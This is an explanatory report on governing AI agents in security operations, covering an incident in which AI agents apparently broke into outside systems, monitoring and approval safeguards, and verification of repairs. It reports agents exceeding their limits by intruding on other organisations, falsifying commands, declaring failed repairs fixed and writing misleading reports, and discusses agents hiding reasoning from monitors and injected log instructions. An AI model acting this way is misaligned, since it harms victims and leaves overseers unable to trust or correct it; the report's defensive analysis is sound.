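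The source of an attack may also find out long before the victim does. An AI agent gained access to Australia's Medicare portal, the website of the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The company behind the agent learned of it in August, and the Australian government heard on 10 September, 84 days after the access and between 10 and 40 days after the company knew. OpenAI, by contrast, told Hugging Face on the same day that it found the connection. Delay matters because the victim has to check its own logs, and an organisation that deletes access logs after 60 days would have had no logs of the June access left to check by 10 September.

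Companies have reason to hesitate before reporting an attack by their own agents, because the report may supply evidence against them. Schneier asks why the US authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the country's computer crime law. A deadline for telling victims, set before any incident, would make it harder for companies to delay because of that risk.

### What an outside investigator needs to see

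What Wijk and colleagues could find depended on their access. On their first visit, which lasted two days, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way contains mostly attackers, so they couldn't use it to estimate what share of the agents joined in. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them the larger set, and they revised the report substantially. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, and that a later agent using the name had coordinated much of the work.

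OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to its own systems, and it could remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, apart from the removals they point out. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. A commenter on the report's page on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access US air crash investigators have.

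The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs was also out of scope. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to examine whether training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would fix it. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

### The changes OpenAI announced

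OpenAI is restricting outgoing connections from its research systems to an approved list, with separate controls that raise an alert if something bypasses the restriction. It is also adding sensors to individual machines, planting tripwires and running automated tests of whether its controls still work. In the largest change, software will now read frontier models' chains of thought during training and testing. OpenAI aims to cover every task in which a model has tools.

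OpenAI wants this software to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule may matter more than the new detection, because the alert of 27 June did reach people, and they let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false.

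The evidence that the changes work is OpenAI's own claim that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its methods after studying this attack, which makes it easier to detect than a new one. A fairer test would be to have an outside team stage new incidents without telling the people on call.

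OpenAI also doesn't give a false alarm rate. It launched tens of thousands of agents for the July tests. If it monitored 20,000 agents a day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, staff would have 20 false alarms to check, which would take ten hours at 30 minutes each. At one in 100, they would have 200, and would either pause many harmless tests or start dismissing alerts quickly.

Reading the agents' reasoning may also become less effective. Wijk and colleagues found that agents that worked hard to falsify their commands did not try to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. Agents that learn their reasoning is being read may write less of it down. A SOC would then depend more on records it can collect without the agents' cooperation, such as logs of their outgoing connections.

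## A remediation agent limited to a fixed list of actions, and how its results are checked

The agents in OpenAI's tests could write and run their own commands. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a SOC agent that can only choose from six kinds of action, and ordinary code turns its choice into a command. This rules out many harmful commands, but a permitted action can still hit the wrong target or fail to work, so the SOC also needs to check the results without relying on the agent.

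### Six permitted actions

The system adds a language model to a SIEM that can also send commands to the company's computers. The model reads an incident and returns an analysis with a list of "intents". An intent names an action and a target, such as "block address 203.0.113.9", but doesn't contain the command itself. The allowed actions are to block a network address, end a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user account, or run a script from a prepared template.

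A central program called the manager then checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format, such as a valid network address. It also checks that the finished command uses only approved programs and contains no characters that would let an attacker add a second command. The manager has command templates for each operating system, so the model chooses the action and the target but never writes the command.

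All traffic between the manager and the model passes through a proxy, a relay program that filters it in both directions. The proxy uses a language model to check whether incoming messages contain an attacker's instructions and whether replies reveal personal data or details of the company's network. Its protection depends on each of these judgements being correct, whereas AIOpsShield avoids such judgements by replacing everything an outsider could have written.

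### One alert from start to finish

Suppose someone on the internet tries 400 passwords on a Linux server.

1. Software on the server sends the failed logins to the manager over an encrypted connection.
2. The manager groups them into one incident and adds the server's identity, a severity score and, where it can, the type of attack.
3. The proxy checks the message. "Failed password for root" describes an attack, so it passes. If a log entry told the reader to ignore its instructions, the proxy would return a standard refusal and the model would never see the message.
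4. The model returns its analysis and the intent "block address 203.0.113.9".
5. The proxy checks the reply.
6. The manager checks the action and the address, fills in the template for the Linux firewall and, in manual mode, waits for an analyst's approval.
7. Software on the server runs the command, and the manager stores the command, the model's reasons and the result.

The manager also limits the number of actions in each cycle and waits before letting the same rule act on the same target again.

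An intruder could plant an obvious instruction to trigger the refusal in step 3 and stop the model from analysing the incident at all, so a SOC should send every message the proxy blocks to an analyst. In step 5, the proxy treats internal network addresses as sensitive, so it could withhold a correct recommendation to block an infected computer inside the company, because the recommendation would contain that computer's address. Koutidis and colleagues don't report how often the proxy withholds correct recommendations.

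### What the evaluation measured

The first test of the proxy used 200 attack texts and 1,000 harmless log lines. Of the attack texts, 150 were harmful requests taken from three public test collections and placed inside plausible log entries. The other 50 were disguised versions, for example with look-alike letters or encoded text. A 14-billion-parameter model running on a single Apple computer classified every text with and without the proxy.

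| | Model alone | With the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack texts detected | 50 of 200 (25%) | 189 of 200 (94.5%) |
| Harmless lines blocked | 0 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
| Median time per message | 0.31 seconds | 14.14 seconds |

The proxy is slow partly because it makes three model calls in a row for each message that passes. When a smaller model screened messages first, the median delay fell to 0.18 seconds, but detection dropped to 58%. A fourteen-second delay is acceptable if an analyst has to approve the action anyway.

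The figures measure how often the system labelled a text as an attack, not how often the model would have obeyed it. Most of the texts were requests that look out of place in a log. The set has no category for false explanations, such as the cover stories that misled models in Canale's tests, so the 94.5% is weak evidence of how the proxy would handle them.

The researchers then simulated three attacks on a live system in manual mode. The 54 alerts led the model to propose 41 actions.

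| Simulated attack | Alerts | Proposed actions | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 26 | 36 address blocks | Correct |
| Program giving an intruder remote control | 14 | 1 process to end | Right action, wrong target |
| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | 4 address blocks | Should have disabled the account |

Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the system kept both kinds of mistake from taking effect, but the test doesn't fully support this because manual mode held back all 41 commands, including the correct ones. The researchers say the manager would have rejected the process action because its target had the wrong format. But the four address blocks were on the list and correctly formatted, so only manual mode stopped them. Blocking the intruder's address does no harm here, but the intruder could still use the stolen account from another address.

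### Permitted actions with the wrong target

A format check can establish that a target is a valid network address, but not that it is the right one, so any action on the list could pass the check and still be applied to the wrong target. The live test doesn't show what would happen in that case, because none of the 41 proposals named an innocent target in a valid format.

| Action | A mistake that passes the format check | How to undo it |
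|---|---|---|
| Block an address | The address belongs to a customer | Remove the firewall rule |
| End a process | The number belongs to a different program on this computer | Restart the program, though its memory is lost |
| Quarantine a file | The payroll program needs the file | Restore the file |
| Delete a file | The payroll program needs the file | Restore a backup, if there is one |
| Disable an account | Another employee has a similar username | Enable the account |
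| Run a prepared script | The script suits a different server | Depends on the script |

The manager could catch some of these mistakes by accepting a process number only if it appears in the incident's records for that computer. It should take network addresses only from the field that the server filled in from the connection. Otherwise, an attacker could type a customer's address as a username and get the customer blocked.

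Fixed lists of actions are common among the few systems that can make changes. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 systems that use language models to run IT services in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*. Fourteen only advised people, six could investigate without changing anything, and two could make changes. Both restricted the available actions, but neither had been tested in a controlled comparison in production that measured recovery and harm.

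### Who decides that a repair worked

Koutidis and colleagues' manager stores the result of each command and retries commands that fail. They describe no rollback and no separate check that the attack has stopped, though a firewall command can succeed while the attack continues by another route.

*Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate applications through the screen, holds that an agent must never certify its own work. Instead, a separate verifier that shares none of the agent's reasoning checks the work using fresh screenshots. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that neither the agent nor the software that performs the action should be able to change the verifier's criteria or records.

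In a SOC, the verifier can be a small program with read-only access. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives such a program three results, which are true, false and unknown. "Unknown" covers changes that take time to appear, so the verifier waits and reads again. Because the verifier changes nothing, it can safely repeat the check as often as necessary.

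A good check covers more than whether the symptom has gone:

- **The change happened.** *Task-State Governance* requires visible evidence of the change, because an agent could otherwise take credit for something that was already true.
- **Nothing else broke.** The same verifier confirms that values the agent was supposed to leave alone are still the same.
- **The repair lasts.** *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for repairs to live systems, tests each one under continuing traffic or after a restart of the affected service.
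- **A different method agrees.** *RIVA* (2026), which looks for differences between a system's intended and actual configuration, checks each property again with another technique instead of relying on one tool.

A test task in *InfraBench* (2026), based on a real incident at a university computing centre, shows why one check isn't enough. After a server was rebuilt, its new identity didn't match the central registry, and the mismatch blocked users' traffic. Some agents saw the status "approved" and stopped, although the registry still held the old key. Others corrected the key but made another server unreachable. Strong attempts passed 14 of the 15 checks, restoring the service but leaving the incident marked as open.

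### Failed repairs reported as fixed

In *SREGym*, an agent submits its repair when it considers the work finished, and a program then checks the live system. Depending on the agent and model, between 40.4% and 78.5% of runs passed. Not every failure was a false claim to have finished the repair, because some agents ran out of time. Even when agents diagnosed the fault correctly, their repairs worked only 68% to 89% of the time. *Incident-Arena* cites a study with a similar result, in which 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action.

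Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) investigated such failures by classifying the errors in agents' runs on ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations tasks. According to Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, which covers 310 of those runs, incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure for all three models. Agents consistently "declare victory" without checking the system's actual state. ITBench wasn't always strict enough to catch this. *SREGym* reports that an agent could "solve" eight of ITBench's 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting programs, which cleared the alert but left the defect in place.

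Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, closed this loophole. They gave agents control of an online service for 90 minutes while about 60 faults came and went. They counted a repair only if the symptom disappeared and did not return, so a restart that helped for a few minutes earned no credit. Across ten methods, no combination of method and model repaired more than 2.4% of the faults.

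One of the ten, Runbook, used fixed rules instead of AI. It ran one scripted action per incident and marked the incident resolved if the action succeeded. Of its 179 actions, only four were on faults that were later repaired. The same mistake can happen without a language model, whenever software treats a successful command as proof that the fault is fixed.

The 2.4% shouldn't be taken as typical of AI agents in late 2026. Tian and colleagues chose inexpensive models and deliberately overloaded them, with about six faults active at a time and each lasting only four to twelve minutes. When one agent faced five faults that lasted until the end of the run, it repaired half of them.

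Evidence from real operations is more limited. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) follows an agent through eight production incidents. The agent always found the right answer eventually, but it often announced a cause, released a fix and then withdrew it. All five incidents that depended on the timing of simultaneous operations began with a false start, and the team released between two and four updates on every incident day.

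The problem also occurs outside operations. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, which claimed a full review or didn't disclose the unread files.

Asking another language model to read the agent's report may not catch a false claim of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that models acting as judges took a confident closing message as evidence of success. On one set of tasks, the researchers could expose the false claims because they checked them against a database. A SOC's verifier should likewise check the state of the firewall or the account directory rather than the ticket.

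### A worked example: blocking an address

Suppose a company runs its booking system on a server called web-3. The 60 employees at a branch office share the internet address 203.0.113.9, and malware on one of their laptops starts guessing passwords for web-3's remote login service. The SOC's agent proposes to block the address. The manager checks it against a list of protected addresses, but the branch changed its internet provider last week and nobody updated the list.

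| Stage | What the SOC specifies |
|---|---|
| Precondition | Login attempts from the address are reaching web-3, the address isn't on the protected list, and web-3 has no rule for it |
| Action | Add firewall rule 118 to web-3, refusing all traffic from the address for 24 hours |
| Postcondition: attack | From one minute after the action, a network sensor still sees attempts from the address, but none reach web-3's login service |
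| Postcondition: side effects | The booking page still loads from head office and every branch |
| Rollback | Remove rule 118, then confirm that the rule is gone and the page loads everywhere |

The manager adds rule 118 at 10.01, and at 10.02 the agent reports that it has blocked the attack. The verifier confirms this from the sensor and the server's log. But the booking page won't load from the branch at 10.02 or 10.03, so the verifier triggers the rollback. The manager removes the rule, and by 10.04 the page loads again.

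The rollback also lets the malware reach the login service again, so the SOC should prepare a narrower replacement, such as a rule that blocks only remote logins from that address. Both postconditions then hold, and an analyst can look for the infected laptop while the branch keeps working.

If the sensor had seen no attempts after 10.01, the verifier would have reported the attack's status as "unknown", because the malware might have paused and the silence wouldn't show that the rule worked. The verifier could make a harmless test connection from the branch, or call an analyst if it still had no answer after a set time. It should also repeat the checks later and after the server next restarts, because a restart erases a firewall rule held only in memory.

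### When rollback doesn't restore everything

Rollback worked here because removing one rule reversed the whole action. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which discusses agents that update themselves, recommends testing rollback in advance, like any other recovery procedure, and identifying irreversible actions before enabling them. Deleting a file, which is on Koutidis and colleagues' list, may be irreversible. Quarantine usually serves the same purpose and is reversible, so a SOC could remove deletion from the list.

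If the SOC can't reverse an action, it may be able to compensate for it. An agent can't recall an email that told 500 employees to change their passwords, but it can send a correction. A snapshot taken before the action helps restore files and settings, but it can't reverse effects outside the system.

Restoring the agent itself can cause new harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, explains that a restored agent may repeat an earlier request in slightly different words. An outside service then treats the request as new and may send a second payment or grant access that someone had revoked. The survey recommends recording irreversible effects and reusing the recorded result instead of repeating the request. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any form of rollback.

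Traces of the abandoned work can also survive on the server that runs the model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an audit in which such traces changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the text. Rebuilding the server's stored state fixed every case.

An agent's success at ordinary tasks doesn't show that it can recover from a failed one. *UndoBench* (2026) measured the two separately and found severe duplicate effects when the confirmation of an action got lost. Recovery can also make an agent more effective. *SREGym* attributes the top agent's higher repair rate to its ability to undo a failed attempt and try again.

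### A log that exposes later edits

To investigate the branch's lost access, the SOC needs to know that nobody has changed the record since. A hash chain can help with this. Each entry gets a hash, or fingerprint, that covers both its own text and the previous fingerprint:

h₁ = H(entry 1)  
h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)  
h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

Here H is the function that calculates the hash. Real fingerprints are much longer than the made-up ones in this table.

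| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.01: rule 118 added to web-3 | None | a41c |
| 2 | 10.03: booking page fails from the branch | a41c | 7e09 |
| 3 | 10.04: rule 118 removed | 7e09 | d3b2 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "booking page loads from the branch". Its fingerprint changes to, say, 19f6, which no longer matches the 7e09 stored in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 would then refer to a fingerprint that no remaining entry has.

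A person who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint after the edit and produce a consistent chain. But the last fingerprint would no longer be d3b2, so the SOC can detect the change if it keeps a copy of that value where the person can't reach it. The SOC can also use the copy to detect the removal of entry 3, since the first two entries would still form a valid chain.

The chain can't show whether an entry was true when it was written. If the agent had falsely recorded at 10.03 that the page loaded from the branch, the chain would preserve that entry just as it would a true one. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore has the software around the model write the records, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. In the example, the verifier would write entry 2.

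The chain also cannot reveal an action that nobody logged. If the agent found another way to reach the firewall and added rule 119, the three entries would still be consistent. The SOC could detect the unlogged change by comparing the chain with the firewall's own list of changes. An attacker may also flood the logging software with events so that it drops some, a problem that the same paper does not solve.

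### Permission before the action, observation after it

Even a complete and accurate log records an action only after it has happened. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, argues that observation alone therefore can't govern agents. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so an alert would have arrived too late to save the live database. Fatmi argues that ordinary access control isn't enough either, because it determines who may act but not whether a particular action should go ahead. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, a survey of how organisations run and maintain agents, describe current practice as mostly after the fact.

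Fatmi proposes a compulsory checkpoint between the agent and its tools. The checkpoint converts each request to a standard form, checks it against the company's rules and the current state of the system, and then permits it, refuses it or defers it to a person. A tool runs only if it receives a signed permission for that exact action. If the checkpoint fails or can't get the information it needs, the action doesn't run. The checkpoint records each decision in a hash chain, along with the version of the rules and a fingerprint of the system's state, so an investigator can later establish why it permitted an action.

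In Fatmi's tests on one computer, 95% of decisions took less than 10 milliseconds, and none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. But Fatmi works for the company that makes Faramesh. One of his figures is also hard to reconcile with his claim that agents can't bypass it. He reports that 99.93% of attempts were covered in normal operation, which by his own definition means about seven in 10,000 ran without a valid permission. He attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests introduced deliberately in the test.

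The main objection to relying on prior permission is that nobody can foresee every harmful effect. In the branch office example, the agent had permission for the block, the address was valid and the rule worked as intended. The harm became visible only when the booking page stopped loading. Fatmi says explicitly that his system does not check whether an action is a good idea.

*SRE-Marathon* offers some experimental support for the objection. A checkpoint enforced rules on every change, and no agent attempted a forbidden operation. But in seven of the 19 combinations of method and model, users had more errors and delays than in a run where nobody intervened. In the worst combination, the total was about 50% higher. Some of this was probably chance, because one of the seven took only five actions in three runs, yet its total was 24% higher. The worst combination took 68 actions, nearly half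 of them on services with no active fault, so the agent's own actions are more likely to have contributed.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its controls include rollback for an authorised action that turns out to have an unintended effect. The checkpoint also depends on observation, because it bases its decisions on the state of the system, which is available only through telemetry. In the branch office example, the outdated address list would have misled Fatmi's checkpoint just as it misled the manager.

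## Human reviewers in security operations: what approval and sampling can catch

Many of the safeguards in the earlier cases rely on a person to approve a repair before it runs or to look through alerts that an agent has already closed. The protection this gives a SOC depends on how many of the agent's mistakes that person catches. People tend to catch fewer mistakes once they have seen the machine's answer. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

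### How analysts check alerts without an agent

Analysts take shortcuts even when no AI is involved. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, observed five junior analysts at a commercial SOC that monitors a European university and some smaller companies. The analysts thought aloud through 400 investigations, two for each of 200 alerts. Real attacks are rare there, so the researchers generated 22 of the alerts by replaying the network traffic of ten attacks into the SOC's sensors, with new times and target addresses.

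In 97% of investigations, the analysts looked at what the computer inside the network had been doing. They considered whether the alert was relevant to the customer in only 53%, and looked at related alerts in 48%. In just one case, an analyst searched the SIEM to see how often an alert had fired before. The analysts relied on memory instead; one remarked that a password-guessing alert "happens quite often". Such shortcuts usually lead to the right conclusion, because most alerts are harmless, but they help an intruder whose activity resembles a familiar false alarm.

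About a year later, four other analysts at the same SOC used a tool that listed the kinds of evidence to collect and prepared some of the searches. It gave them evidence but no verdict to agree with. They considered relevance in all 36 investigations and related alerts in 89%. For attack alerts, the median number of steps fell from 8 to 5.5. With so few analysts, some of the difference may be due to the analysts rather than the tool.

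### When the agent's verdict is on the screen

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how seeing an AI agent's verdict affects an analyst's own judgement. Bono works at Microsoft, which sells the agent, and recruited 167 professional analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, while a control group of 52 saw neither.

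The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and attaching a plausible reason. Every queue contained one malicious email the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email it had supposedly flagged. The table gives the share of analysts who reached the same answer as the agent.

| Agent's verdict | Verdict shown | Control group |
|---|---|---|
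| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict therefore missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group, even though Bono had warned them that about 5% of these verdicts were wrong. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the size of the gap is uncertain, with a range of roughly 12 to 46 percentage points. The order of the emails may also have contributed, because the group with verdicts saw the cleared emails last, while the control group saw all emails in random order.

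Wrong "malicious" verdicts made much less difference, and analysts who saw the verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails. Bono concludes that these analysts were not rubber-stamping the agent's alarms. That is plausible, but the trial was too small to rule out that wrong "malicious" verdicts had an effect of up to about 25 points.

Bono also concludes that analysts should not review "not malicious" verdicts, because they mostly agree with the agent. Microsoft's product already skips this review, and Bono estimates that most of the agent's productivity gain comes from skipping it. However, analysts who saw the wrong verdicts still caught 54% of the attacks behind them, and a SOC that closes those emails unread would catch none. Another option is to review a sample with the verdict hidden. This would probably produce more false alarms, since the control group wrongly called 35% of the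 harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% for the group that saw the verdicts. In a sample of 50 harmless closures, that is 17 or 18 false alarms instead of seven. Showing the reviewer the agent's reasons after she has recorded her own answer would probably clear up many of them.

Studies outside security suggest that effort and motivation affect how often people catch AI errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that cadets at the US military academy had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks, after adjustment for factors such as age and trust in AI.

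*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. When experts did a task from their own job, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent. Bono's trial is a partial exception. Its participants were professionals whose pay depended on accuracy and speed, but the emails did not come from their own employers.

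### What an approval rate measures

The largest published figures on approvals come from coding agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported an earlier figure of 93%.

Reviewers can have a high approval rate and still be checking carefully. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are harmful. A reviewer who refuses exactly those ten approves 99%, and so does a reviewer who refuses ten harmless requests and approves every harmful one. The SOC needs to measure the share of harmful requests that reviewers refuse, which it can do only with requests whose correct answer it already knows.

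In a test run by Anthropic, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to the blog Hyrax. They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was making the case for a mode in which this classifier replaces most prompts. A fair comparison would also need the number of harmless commands that people and the classifier each blocked.

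Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of single prompts. Users may reject plans more often simply because they can object to a clumsy plan as well as a dangerous one, but a plan also contains more information than a typical prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in real products show one raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports of file problems it examined, 105 involved a weakness in user review. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

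For a SOC, the equivalent of the raw command is "disable user j.moreau". A more useful request would add that the account runs the nightly payroll transfer, that it has two open sessions, and that an administrator can re-enable it in a minute.

Reviewers' decisions also change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, with a median of 17 reviews each. Between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The code may have improved, so the trend doesn't prove that reviewers became careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, cautions that repeated approval may come from fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. A vendor that treats each approval as a preference and then stops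 asking could be mistaking fatigue for a preference.

Experienced users seem to replace some approvals with interruptions. Resilient Cyber reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share passes 40% by their 750th session. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. Interrupting works for long programming tasks, but containment usually happens too quickly for a reviewer to interrupt it.

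### Approvals that go out of date

A request can be correct when the agent sends it and wrong by the time someone approves it. Suppose at 2.10 a.m. an agent asks to isolate an infected laptop by its address, 10.4.7.22. At 2.40 the laptop's owner shuts it down, and the network gives the address to a hospital workstation. At 3.05 the analyst returns from another incident, finds the evidence about the laptop convincing and approves the request, so the agent isolates the workstation instead.

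The same gap between checking and acting caused the AWS race condition, but a human approver makes it much longer. Suppose approval requests wait 55 minutes, the average for alerts in Kohgadai's survey, and the relevant facts change at random once every four hours on average. About one request in five will then be out of date when someone reads it.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) examines approvals that are tied to one exact effect, so that permission for one action can't serve for another. For the laptop, the approval should specify:

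- the device's permanent identifier, not its current network address
- the exact command and how long the isolation lasts
- the facts that justify it, such as the malware still running on that device
- a time after which the approval expires.

The software that carries out the command checks these facts again just before doing so, and prompts the analyst for a new decision if any have changed. At night, an approval request may expire before anyone answers it. The SOC can prepare for this by allowing a milder step in the meantime, such as blocking the laptop's connections to servers but not to the internet.

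An agent may also lose a job to another agent while it waits for approval. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a check that stops the first agent from acting, even if nobody has told it about the handover. Each piece of work has a number that goes up with every handover, and the target system refuses commands that carry an old number. Commands with a current number must still pass the usual checks.

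Tying approvals to exact effects doesn't catch anything the rules don't cover. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attack that split one large payment into small ones succeeded every time, because each small payment was below the approval threshold. When the system also limited the total, the attack never succeeded. An agent that needs approval to isolate more than ten laptops could similarly avoid the rule by isolating five at a time.

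Standing approvals are a related problem. Some coding tools let a user approve a kind of action for a whole session or longer. An approval given during a quiet period can then still apply when the agent is reading logs that an attacker has written to.

### Which actions can run without approval

If people catch few errors and get worse with each prompt, a SOC has good reason to ask them less often. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time. A good record with one class does not count towards another, and some actions always need approval. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach at the oil company ExxonMobil. What an agent can do is assessed separately from what the company permits it to do, so a capable agent may still have little authority. At the middle level, actions must have human approval,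 be reversible, or have their harm limited in some other way.

A record of correct decisions supports more autonomy only up to a point. If an agent has made n decisions with no errors, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 correct isolations, the rate could be as high as about 1%. An agent that isolates 2,000 laptops a year could then make up to about 20 wrong isolations, each of which an analyst can undo in minutes. Many SOCs would accept this in return for faster containment.

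An agent with the same record for deleting mailboxes could still cause up to 20 permanent losses in 2,000 deletions. Showing that its error rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 correct deletions, and few SOCs delete that many mailboxes. SOCs therefore often can't collect a long record for the actions that most need one. This is a strong reason to keep human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. A tired approver adds little protection, but reserving approval for a few such actions gives the approver time to check each one.

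The calculation assumes that someone independently confirmed that each decision was right. If the record consists of approvals by analysts who had seen the agent's recommendation, some decisions counted as correct may be errors the analysts accepted. The record also becomes weaker evidence whenever the model or its instructions change.

### Looking for missed attacks among closed alerts

When an agent closes alerts by itself, a SOC can have analysts review a random sample. Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive each day, of which ten are attacks. The agent wrongly closes 5% of the attacks, or one every two days, and correctly closes 891 harmless alerts. The share of closures that hide an attack is

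p = 0.5 ÷ 891.5 ≈ 0.056%

or about one in 1,800. The chance that a sample of n closures contains at least one missed attack is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%, n must be about 5,300. At 50 reviews a day that takes 107 days, during which the agent misses about 53 attacks.

This assumes the reviewer recognises every missed attack in the sample. The miss rates from Bono's email trial give a rough idea of what happens when the reviewer misses some.

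| Reviewer | Missed attacks recognised | Closures to review | Days at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 5,300 | 107 |
| Agent's verdict hidden | 83% | 6,400 | 129 |
| Agent's verdict shown | 54% | 9,900 | 198 |

Fifty reviews a day would also occupy nearly five analysts full-time. In Kohgadai's survey, a thorough investigation takes a median of about 45 minutes, so 50 would take 37.5 hours. The median organisation in the survey receives about 100 alerts a day, not 1,000. If the proportions were the same, it would need 60 days to reach 5,300 reviews even if it reviewed every closure.

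The example assumes that 1% of alerts are attacks, which is generous. Ndichu and colleagues cite a rate of one in 10,000 from one large SOC. At that rate, the reviewers would need to check about 540,000 closures, which would take almost 30 years at 50 a day.

A SOC can find missed attacks with fewer reviews by choosing which closures to check. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* found that agents often dismissed attacks when their searches had retrieved no records, so those closures are an obvious group to check first. If a tenth of all closures contained 80% of the missed attacks, sampling only from that tenth would give a 95% chance of including a miss after about 670 reviews, or two weeks. The SOC still needs a smaller random sample from the rest to learn whether it has misjudged which closures are risky.

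Having a second AI agent review the closures is cheaper but may repeat the first one's mistakes. The same paper tested five AI approaches on 1,247 alerts, including 225 attacks, and all five missed the same 26. If each had independently missed half the attacks, only about seven would have escaped all five. The overlap suggests that some attacks are hard for all such agents. A redesigned agent caught 23 of the 26, and far fewer of its searches came back empty, so a reviewer that gathers evidence differently may be more useful than several similar ones.

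### Planting attacks to measure the miss rate

Random sampling is a slow way to find missed attacks because almost every closure is harmless. A SOC can avoid this by planting attacks, much as Kersten and colleagues did when they replayed traffic into the sensors. Each planted attack tests whether the agent misses it, and nobody has to search for it afterwards.

An agent that misses 5% of attacks has a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of catching 59 in a row. So if the agent catches all 59 planted attacks, the SOC can conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. To reach the same conclusion from the random sample, the SOC would need to review about 5,300 closures and find no missed attacks.

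Requiring a perfect score will fail many good agents. An agent that misses only 1% of attacks has a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 59. With 93 tests, the SOC can allow one miss and still conclude that the miss rate is below 5%, and this agent's chance of passing rises from 55% to 76%.

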